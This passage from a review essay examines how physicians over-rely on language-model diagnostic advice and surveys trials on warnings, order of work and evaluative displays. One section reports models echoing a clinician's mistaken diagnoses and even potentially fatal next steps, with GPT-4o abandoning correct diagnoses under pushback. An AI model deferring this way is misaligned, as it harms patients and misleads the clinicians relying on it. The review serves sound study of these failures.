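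One older experiment comes close to the comparison missing from Qazi's trial. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and written advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. The experiment also varied the advice's label, so that some physicians believed an AI had produced it and others believed an experienced radiologist had.

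Both kinds of physician did much worse when the advice was inaccurate, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a similar result for a newer kind of advice. In a randomised study, internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed it came from. This is weaker evidence about whether clinicians notice errors, because adopting the advice equally often was sensible if the advice was good.

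So far, the reply seems right about the cause, which matters for choosing a remedy. The radiologists in Gaube's experiment already thought less of the AI's advice, and it still misled them, so reminding doctors that a machine wrote the answer may not be enough. It might be enough if the cause were too much trust in machines themselves.

A model can still do more harm than a colleague who gives equally bad advice, because the model's advice can come earlier and more often. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after they have reviewed the case themselves. A system that shows advice with every case may lead the doctor to look for findings that fit the advice.

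*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards for judging whether a person relies too much on an AI. By the outcome-graded standard, she should accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, though nobody can know beforehand which it is. By the strategy-graded standard, she should accept it when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. Suppose an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%. If she is unsure and follows the AI when it is wrong, she has over-relied by the outcome-graded standard but not by the strategy-graded one.

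Much of what trials count as overreliance could be reasonable by the second standard. Physicians who have usually found ChatGPT reliable have some reason to follow it on cases they can't work out. That defence is weak in the case of the woman with the drooping eyelids, because the antibody result favoured another diagnosis and the electromyogram didn't exist.

### Finding hallucinations in the text

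In Qazi's trial, a physician who ignored the model's recommendation could reach the right diagnosis without noticing the error. A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* measured directly whether clinicians notice errors. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians who read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of its hallucinations, and about 13% of the clinicians detected none.

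At that rate, three clinicians reading the same answer would together still miss about 60% of the hallucinations, even if each worked independently. They would probably miss more than that, because the most plausible errors would tend to get past all of them.

Interpreting the detection rate requires knowing how often the clinicians flagged true statements. A reader who flagged one statement in six at random would also catch about 16% of the errors. If the clinicians flagged true statements just as often, they couldn't tell them from errors, but if they rarely did, they were cautious but able to recognize some errors.

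Clinicians were no better at detecting the model's errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This is arguably more worrying than the low average detection rate, because a busy doctor who can't check everything could still protect her patients fairly well by reading the high-stakes answers closely and skimming the rest. These clinicians either didn't do that or did it without finding more errors.

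The participants were junior and the model was old. A newer model may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors could be harder to spot, so we can't infer whether the 15.8% figure would be higher or lower with a newer model.

### When the AI's label shapes the evidence

Doctors can sometimes discover an error later by seeing how their patients do. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such outcomes. They recruited physicians online (105 in one experiment and 118 in another, after exclusions) and asked them to treat an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome.

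Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

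| | Highly sensitive | Lowly sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness, 0–100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness, 0–100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians came to believe the labels, and in the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. The number of recoveries they saw there helps to explain why. The average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but only about 11 of the others. At a 70% recovery rate, about 16 patients in the first group and 8 in the second would get better. Anyone who judged the drug by the number of recoveries would conclude that it worked twice as well in the first group.

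To see whether the AI was right, the physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But she had left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, because the AI had predicted that the drug would help them. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave more doses to the "lowly sensitive" patients also thought the drug worked better in them. This correlation fits the explanation but can't prove it.

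Something similar can happen with retrieved literature, because PULSE searches only for diagnoses its model has already proposed. In both cases, the evidence the physician sees depends on the AI's first judgement and seldom contradicts it.

These experiments were also about treatment rather than diagnosis, and the physicians had no patient histories and no prior knowledge of the disease. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed someone had already validated the AI. Because the physicians had so little other information, it was reasonable to follow the label at first, but less reasonable to keep following it after 60 outcomes.

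The two experiments don't show a special trust in machines. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when anonymous internet users did the same task without being expressly told that the classification came from an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

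### How much experience helps

Wrong suggestions mislead experienced clinicians less often than inexperienced ones, but still often. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

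The most experienced readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The test was severe, because ten correct suggestions in a row would persuade most people that a product works.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for someone with less experience, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

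This is a particular problem for retrieved evidence, because doctors tend to look things up when they don't know the answer. An experienced doctor who asks whether giant cell arteritis can occur with normal blood tests is closer to a student on that question. She knows how to read a study, which the student may not, but she has no remembered answer to compare with the model's.

It is less clear that some doctors are reliably better than others at resisting bad advice. Gaube and colleagues describe the 28% of radiologists who got both of their misadvised cases wrong as susceptible, and the 28% who got both right as critical. But each radiologist had only two such cases, and overall they got about half of them wrong. If every radiologist had had an even chance on each case, 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right, which is close to the reported figures. A hospital that used a test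 this short to choose its most careful reviewers would therefore be choosing them mostly by luck.

Gaube and colleagues found that physicians often followed inaccurate advice but felt less sure when they did, and that both groups were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. The physicians had some doubt, which didn't change their diagnosis but could have prompted them to call a colleague.

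### Explanations that did not help

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing clinicians why a model gave its answer helps them when the model is wrong. The 457 clinicians, from 13 US states, assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Because the comparison is with unaided accuracy, the drop shows that the biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, not just that they lacked good advice. Qazi's trial can't distinguish between the two. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore the clinicians' accuracy.

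Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, report a randomised trial of AI explanations in words with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation.

A cited paper is a different kind of explanation, because someone other than the model wrote it and the doctor can read it. These studies provide very little evidence on whether that helps. In the table, "none described" means that published summaries of the study mention no references, although the clinicians may have seen some.

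| Study | What clinicians saw besides the case | Cited sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, some altered | None described |
| Junior clinicians, reported by Ashoo | Medical information from GPT-4o | None described |
| Vinas and colleagues | An AI label, then the patient's outcome | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | Written advice on an X-ray | No |
| Consultation advice, October 2026 | Advice labelled as AI or human | None described |
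| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested rating for each mammogram | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A prediction, with or without highlighted X-ray areas | No |
| Teng and colleagues | AI explanations, correct or misleading | None described |

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports a further trial, in which acute care physicians read abstracts fabricated by language models and were willing to act on them. The well-structured prose was enough to convince them. Looking up the paper would expose such a fabrication at level 1, but doctors skip this check if they read only the system's summary of a paper or an abstract pasted into the answer.

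ALLIANCE gave physicians references, but it had no group that saw the same answers without them, so it can't show whether the references reduced or increased overreliance.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and most don't. Even an accurate account of how the model reached its answer may leave the person unable to tell whether the answer is right.

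Their example is a maze. An AI tells you that there is a way through. Without an explanation, you can trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the route, you can follow the line with a finger and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. You then only need to solve the mazes where the AI failed. (The check works in one direction only. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.)

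When checking is easy, even a poor adviser is worth having. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the person alone is right in a share *h*, and she can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts those answers and works out the others herself, so her accuracy becomes

$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is 80% accurate alone and an AI that is 10% accurate. If the person recognizes every correct AI answer and is still 80% accurate on the other 90% of cases, together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

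In ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed was right in 33.3% of cases, and its users were right in 22.2% before using it. By the same formula, perfect checking would have raised the users' accuracy to roughly 48%, but they reached only 33.3%. The 48% estimate is too high because it assumes that physicians did equally well on the cases the system got right and the ones it got wrong, and hard cases are usually hard for both.

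To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In three others the pair also did better, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The remaining 21, including one on treating sepsis, showed no such benefit. The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes were on mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, and none was medical.

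Whether a retrieved source lets a doctor verify the model's answer depends on what the doctor is trying to check. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reader can find the error only by reading the rest of the review, which ends in disappointment.

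A level 1 check is like the question about Einstein. If the system answers that seven of 177 patients with giant cell arteritis had two normal blood tests, and quotes the sentence from the abstract that reports this, a doctor can check the answer in a few seconds with hardly any expertise. The quotation has to come from the paper itself, because a doctor given the model's paraphrase would still have to verify the claim.

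At level 2 the same quotation isn't enough. To notice that the 4% is a share of people who have the disease, the doctor needs the abstract, some knowledge of statistics and a reason to be suspicious. A system could make this easier by showing, next to each figure, how many patients were studied and how the researchers chose them. Fok and Weld expect such partial help to be useful, just as a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would still save most of the work.

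Level 3 is like the film review. For the man with the broken pelvis, the six cancer abstracts are like the highlighted praise. Each is genuine and relevant, but together they support the wrong diagnosis. Fok and Weld's second maze fits his case even better. It has three exits, and the question is which one is nearest. A drawing of the route to one exit shows that it can be reached, but doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that this drawing would not help, but that a drawing of the shortest route to each exit would.

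A differential diagnosis is also a choice between alternatives, so the patient's doctor needs the best evidence for immobilisation as well as for cancer. The radiology reports by Wind and colleagues come closest to providing this, because they covered every option. The radiologist's improvement with them fits the prediction, but a study with one reader and no control group can't confirm it.

More transparency doesn't necessarily make verification easier. Deep-DxSearch's search log and HEG-TKG's list of stored links are both too long for a doctor to use while deciding on a diagnosis.

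Fok and Weld also think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation reflects how the AI really reached its answer. That holds at level 1, where the doctor can confirm the figure of seven out of 177 no matter how the model got it. At level 3, she often can't verify the diagnosis from the sources, so it still matters whether the sources influenced the answer.

A doctor who finds a bad reference still doesn't know whether the diagnosis is wrong. Fok and Weld warn that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, so if she rejects the diagnosis because its citation is irrelevant, she may be rejecting a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to work out the case from the beginning, so checking the citation has saved her no time.

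Sometimes the quickest way to check a diagnosis is to look at a fact about the patient. The antibody result counted against ALS and was faster to check than any paper on the disease. Similarly, the normal calcium on admission counted against cancer in the man with the broken pelvis. If a system pointed to the finding that best separates its first two diagnoses, the doctor could check it in seconds, even at level 3.

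Ashoo notes that there is relatively little direct evidence on whether physicians can spot an error in a model's synthesis when every citation is accurate. The error in the ALS recommendation was easier to spot, because the recommendation relied on a test that nobody had done. A harder trial would deliberately include answers like the one PULSE gave about the high calcium, which cited real abstracts and made true statements but ranked the wrong diagnosis first.

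## How should the work be arranged so that clinicians use their own judgement?

Clinicians miss many of a model's errors once they have seen its answer. One possible remedy is to have them write down their own diagnosis first, so that they can compare the two. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that tested this and two similar techniques on a general task. The techniques slightly reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, but they did not significantly improve overall performance, and people liked them least of the designs tested.

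Two medical studies have directly compared diagnosing before consulting a model with diagnosing afterwards. Neither found that diagnosing first made clinicians more accurate, and in one, the physicians who diagnosed first gave final answers closer to the model's.

### Diagnosing before or after the model

Everett and colleagues used a long set of instructions to make GPT-4 work through cases with physicians. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six vignettes. Forty-three diagnosed each patient first, using conventional resources such as UpToDate, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The other 27 pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before writing anything.

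In both groups, the system could then produce a synthesis, a table of all the diagnoses that showed whether the clinician, the model or both had proposed each one, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The clinician could question any of it in a chat before submitting a final answer. The system did not show retrieved papers.

Physicians who didn't know where the answers came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 85% when the model went first, 82% when the clinician went first and 75% with conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

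The 75% is what the clinician-first physicians scored before they consulted the model, not the score of a separate control group, so some of their seven-point gain may have come from looking at the case a second time. The trial also had no group that used the model without the synthesis. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement because Goh and colleagues had found no significant gain from an ordinary chatbot on the same vignettes. That is plausible, but only 8% of the physicians in this trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, which could also help explain the different results.

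Having clinicians answer first lets researchers see what the model changed. In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Yet at least 96% of the physicians in each group agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis. Much of that confidence may have been justified, since many of their answers were already good and a second opinion from a strong model is a reason to be surer. But the survey questions were about the tool in general, so the responses don't show whether physicians felt less sure in the cases where their scores fell.

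Going first didn't make the physicians question the model more, either. A third of the clinician-first group wrote nothing to it beyond the required case and answers, compared with 11% of the model-first group. All the physicians in that third still changed some of their answers after reading the model's analysis. One physician in the model-first group challenged the system's statement that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) had a fever, and the system immediately accepted the correction.

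### Revising a diagnosis after seeing PULSE's

Huang and colleagues compared the two orders using PULSE, which does retrieve literature, on 82 real endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case unaided, then went through them again with PULSE's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

The five specialists in the first group had correction rates of 35.4% to 47.2%, measured as the share of their initial errors that they fixed. The misleading rate was lower than the correction rate for all five, but it wasn't negligible. One specialist started with 29 correct diagnoses and corrected 25 of the other 53, which would have made 54. Nobody in the group finished with more than 46, so this specialist must have abandoned at least eight of the original 29. The same arithmetic for all five puts the average misleading rate somewhere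 between 15% and 40%. Huang and colleagues say that physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. That is fair as a share of all their decisions, but less so as a share of the diagnoses they initially got right.

PULSE was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The published percentages can be converted into numbers of cases:

| | Diagnosed first, then revised | Had the output from the start |
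|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5 specialists | 3 specialists, 3 residents |
| Final top-1 accuracy | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–62.2% |
| Agreement with PULSE | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Right when PULSE was wrong (of 35 cases) | 0–3 | 3–14 |
| Wrong when PULSE was right (of 47 cases) | 4–10 | 6–20 |

Agreement here is a correlation, which would be 1 if the physician and PULSE were right and wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 if their results were unrelated. Committing to a diagnosis first did not lower the correlation. The fourth row is more worrying because it shows that, after revising, no specialist in the first group was right in more than three of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, and at least one was right in none.

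This doesn't show that the order caused the difference. The groups were very small, Huang and colleagues did not assign physicians to them at random, and only one group included residents. Physicians in the second group did not record an unaided diagnosis, so nobody can calculate how often PULSE misled them.

Diagnosing first might increase agreement with the model, though. On the second pass, the specialists had already read the case, so PULSE's output was the only new information. They were also right in only about 35% of cases unaided, compared with 57% for PULSE, so when the two disagreed, PULSE was more likely to be right. Writing down a diagnosis lets a doctor compare it with the model's answer but gives her no new reason to prefer her own.

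Huang and colleagues interpret the lower agreement in the second group as a sign that those physicians kept their independent judgement. That may be partly true, but physicians in that group also missed between 6 and 20 of the diagnoses that PULSE got right, and someone who only skimmed its output would show low agreement too. Huang and colleagues also say that wrong suggestions influenced physicians particularly when the output came early, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth row of the table.

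*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution about figures like these. Clinicians often use part of a model's output without accepting or rejecting all of it. A doctor who wrongly adopts PULSE's diagnosis of cancer may order a PTHrP test because of it, and the result could lead her back to the right diagnosis. A study that scores one final answer per case would count only the mistake.

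### When the clinician misleads the model

A second problem with asking the clinician to go first is that the model may repeat her diagnoses if she shares them. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently and disregard the clinician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases they checked later, the model's own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when she had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

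A doctor in this position might think that two independent assessments agreed, when the model had partly repeated her own. She would then become more confident without having any new evidence.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on a larger scale, with simulated clinicians. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, and ran each case 20 times. Each model received the case first alone, then with an expert's differential diagnosis and next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model's list included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

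With the expert's input, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. However, the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying from it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

They then replaced the expert with a clinician who had not thought of the correct diagnosis. On average, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often than when they had worked alone. The drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to none for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. The clinician also proposed next steps that could delay the right treatment or harm the patient. Other clinicians had rated some of these steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those in at least one run.

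Arguing with a model didn't reliably reveal whether it was right. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time the simulated clinician argued for the correct one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering usually kept their diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. They gave up a right diagnosis only 6–7% of the time and accepted a correction only 26–28% of the time. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing about the patient by persuading GPT-4o, and not much more by failing to persuade GPT-5.

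Some of the remedies are easy to apply. Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's input that she was not confident in her reasoning. The three models they tested then recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the mistaken clinician's input, and still benefited from the expert's input. They also repeated the mildly and moderately harmful steps much less consistently, though GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones in at least some runs. Another remedy was to run the case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged across the 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

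The most thorough remedy is to keep the clinician's opinion out of the model's first prompt. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's differential diagnosis before entering any human reasoning, at least for models that are easily swayed. The system could store that diagnosis and show it to the clinician only after she has recorded her own. Everett and colleagues instead had clinicians paste their answers into the same prompt as the case.

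The separation probably matters even more for a system that retrieves evidence, although neither study tested one. If the doctor treating the man with the broken pelvis typed "high calcium, probably lung cancer" into PULSE, it might never look up immobilisation and might return her own guess as a ranked diagnosis with six genuine abstracts.

### A traffic light on the answer

Another approach keeps the order the same but warns clinicians about particular answers. Qazi's group tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. About half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw how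 accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation.

Ratings from three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, determined the colour of the light. According to the trial's registration, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation and the system averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

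Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six vignettes, so if the whole gain came from the three with errors, it would be about 15 points on those, a large effect for a warning that takes a second to read. But some of the gain may have come from physicians trusting the sound recommendations more. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so it can't show which helped.

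A red light seems to restore the physician's judgement. It indicates that something may be wrong but not what, so she has to go back to the case. With a green light she has little reason to look further, and she then defers to three models instead of one.

This trade-off may be worthwhile, depending on how many of the errors the light marks red. In an invented example, a model makes 20 errors and a doctor without any warnings catches 8 of them (40%). With the light, she catches 80% of the errors marked red but, because she relaxes, only 20% of the rest. If the light marks 15 of the 20 errors, she catches 12 of those and 1 of the others, or 13 in total. If it marks only 5, she catches 4 of those and 3 of the others, or 7 in total, which is fewer than she caught without it. With these numbers, the light has to mark at least 7 of the 20 errors for her to catch more than she would without it.

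The trial probably overstated how well the light catches errors. The researchers had planted the errors, so none of the three models was checking its own mistakes. In practice, the light would have to catch errors made by the model giving the advice, and one of the three judges, GPT-5.1, was assessing recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The other two models learned from much of the same medical literature and may well make similar errors. If PULSE leans towards cancer whenever a patient has an alarming blood test, another language model may do the same and miss the mistake.

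A fairer test would use errors that the model made on its own and report how many the light failed to flag. The researchers could also deliberately show some physicians the wrong colour. If physicians accept bad recommendations more often with a false green light than with no light, they have shifted some of their deference to the light.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The traffic light and both orders of work still give the clinician an answer. Miller argues that decision support should often not do this. He compares two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. Most AI tools that explain their answers work like Bluster. Miller calls AI that works like Prudence "evaluative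 AI".

When an ordinary tool explains a diagnosis of cancer, the doctor spends her effort working out why the tool gave that diagnosis. An evaluative tool lets her spend that effort on why the patient's calcium is high. Miller also expects overreliance and underreliance to fall, because there is no recommendation to follow or reject.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using the "weight of evidence", a statistical measure of how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. For two diagnoses, A and B, it can be written as

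$$W=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{finding}\mid A)}{P(\text{finding}\mid B)}$$

A positive weight favours A, a negative weight favours B, and zero means that the finding doesn't help to choose between them. Here is how it could look for the man with high calcium, with invented percentages and immobilisation as diagnosis A:

| Finding | How often with immobilisation | How often with cancer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
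| Calcium normal on admission | 95% | 10% | +0.98 |
| Low PTH | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Weight loss | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Former smoker | 40% | 80% | −0.30 |
| 7 mm lung nodule | 20% | 50% | −0.40 |

The weights add up to +0.28, so together the findings are about 1.9 times as likely if he has immobilisation hypercalcaemia as if he has the other diagnosis. The sum treats the findings as independent, although smoking and lung nodules are related, and it leaves out how common each condition is in patients like him. The doctor can quickly see which findings separate the two diagnoses and which fit both, so level 3 review is much easier than with six abstracts.

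The percentages are hard to get because case reports and reviews seldom state how often a finding occurs in each of two competing diseases. A language model that filled in missing percentages without a source could produce a very persuasive table of made-up numbers. Even without percentages, a system could mark each finding as favouring one diagnosis, the other or neither, and link it to a source.

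In behavioural experiments, Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against each hypothesis than when given a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also relied less on the AI, though underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same method to images and includes a web demonstration in which a user picks a possible skin cancer diagnosis and sees the evidence for and against it. The demonstration shows that such a display is feasible in medicine, but not that it helps clinicians. The closest clinical test is by Wind and colleagues, in which a single radiologist improved after reading neutral reports on every answer option.

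If the doctor has to supply the hypotheses, evaluative AI can't help with a disease she never thinks of. Suggesting such diseases was the main benefit of AMIE in the study by McDuff and colleagues. Miller does allow a tool to help narrow down the options, so a system could offer a short, unranked list.

Such a list needs care, as a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists suggests. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had each radiologist diagnose 20 cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

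| Output | Gain in accuracy over no help | Share following the first-listed diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Showing radiologists alternative diagnoses did not make them more critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so radiologists stop looking beyond it. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis, a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread, was not among the five listed, but it was in the step-by-step output.

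The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also made it more accurate. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference. The percentages in the last column are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the cases differed between formats.

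The result doesn't refute Miller, because the list was still a form of Bluster. It put a "best fit" at the top and mostly explained why the other four were less likely. But the result does mean that designers can't get the benefit of evaluative AI just by adding alternatives below the answer; the display also has to present a serious case for each one.

An evaluative display also takes more work to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller proposes his approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that are infrequent and leave time to explore the options, which would include a puzzling case of high calcium but not a sore throat when the waiting room is full.

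### What physicians say they want

Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster when he described the two friends during a talk. It is easy to prefer Prudence when hearing only a description. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, instead had 37 physicians score and rank actual analyses of nine cases, produced by six language models and by human physicians. Each analysis included the questions asked of a simulated patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment.

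The best models ranked above most of the physicians. An analysis's rank depended most on whether it seemed clinically acceptable, meaning that it was feasible and useful and took account of risk. It depended next on whether the questions to the patient followed a logical order, and then on whether the diagnosis was accurate. The physicians often distrusted an analysis because evidence was missing, even when the diagnosis was right. One complained that a model had diagnosed tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. Another objected to high-dose diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water, for a severely malnourished tuberculosis patient.

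These physicians mostly wanted more evidence about the patient. A link to a good review of tuberculosis would not have answered the first complaint, because the physician wanted to know whether anyone had tested the patient for it. A system that retrieves literature provides a different kind of evidence, so it may not fill the gap that bothers physicians most.

Xu and colleagues propose designs based on the comments. One is a summary panel with the proposed diagnosis, the key evidence for it and the relevant evidence against it. Another would let a physician highlight a step in the model's reasoning and ask for evidence on that step or for a different line of reasoning. A third would replace the single confidence score with separate indicators, for example of how coherent the reasoning is and how complete the evidence is. They have not tested whether any of these designs helps physicians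 catch errors.

Physicians' preferences are a poor substitute for that test. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found all three kinds of output about equally helpful, although only one significantly improved their accuracy. In Buçinca's experiments, people liked least the designs that best protected them from wrong advice.

### An order of work worth testing

These pieces could fit together as follows:

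1. The system analyses the case without seeing the clinician's opinion, and stores the result.
2. The clinician records her leading diagnosis, one alternative and how sure she is of each.
3. The system retrieves evidence for and against every diagnosis on either list, in no particular order, and points to the finding or test that would best separate the leading candidates.
4. The clinician checks that finding or orders that test, and then decides.

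Suppose the doctor writes down cancer as her diagnosis for the man with the broken pelvis, with multiple myeloma as the alternative. The stored analysis adds immobilisation, which she had not considered. She sees that his calcium was normal on admission and that nobody has measured his PTHrP, but the screen never recommends a diagnosis.

Nobody has tested this combination. A trial would have to randomly assign clinicians either to it or to the same stored analysis presented as an ordinary recommendation with references. The main outcome would be accuracy in cases where the stored analysis ranks the wrong diagnosis first. In the PULSE experiment, physicians who had committed to their own diagnosis and had seen a recommendation did very badly on such cases. If clinicians who see only the evidence do no better than those who see a recommendation, the recommendation was not the cause of the poor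 accuracy.

The steps would also take time. The physicians in Everett's study spent ten to twelve minutes on each written case, with the history, examination and test results already in front of them.

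## Who is accountable for the diagnosis, and what record does that require?

The physician is accountable for the diagnosis, however the hospital arranges the work. In the US, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted a policy on AI in April 2024, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that follows. The policy isn't binding, but the boards that the federation represents can license and discipline physicians. There are 71 of them, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The World Medical Association (WMA) also leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician.

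A physician who follows the AI's advice should be able to give a reason. Simply doing what the system recommends may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. If she departs from the advice, she should write down why and be ready to defend the decision. For example, if PULSE tells her that the man with the broken pelvis has cancer, she needs a reason whether or not she agrees, but she needs to write it down only if she disagrees. FSMB wants the record to show how she used the output in either case, but disagreeing still takes more writing, which makes it a little easier to agree.

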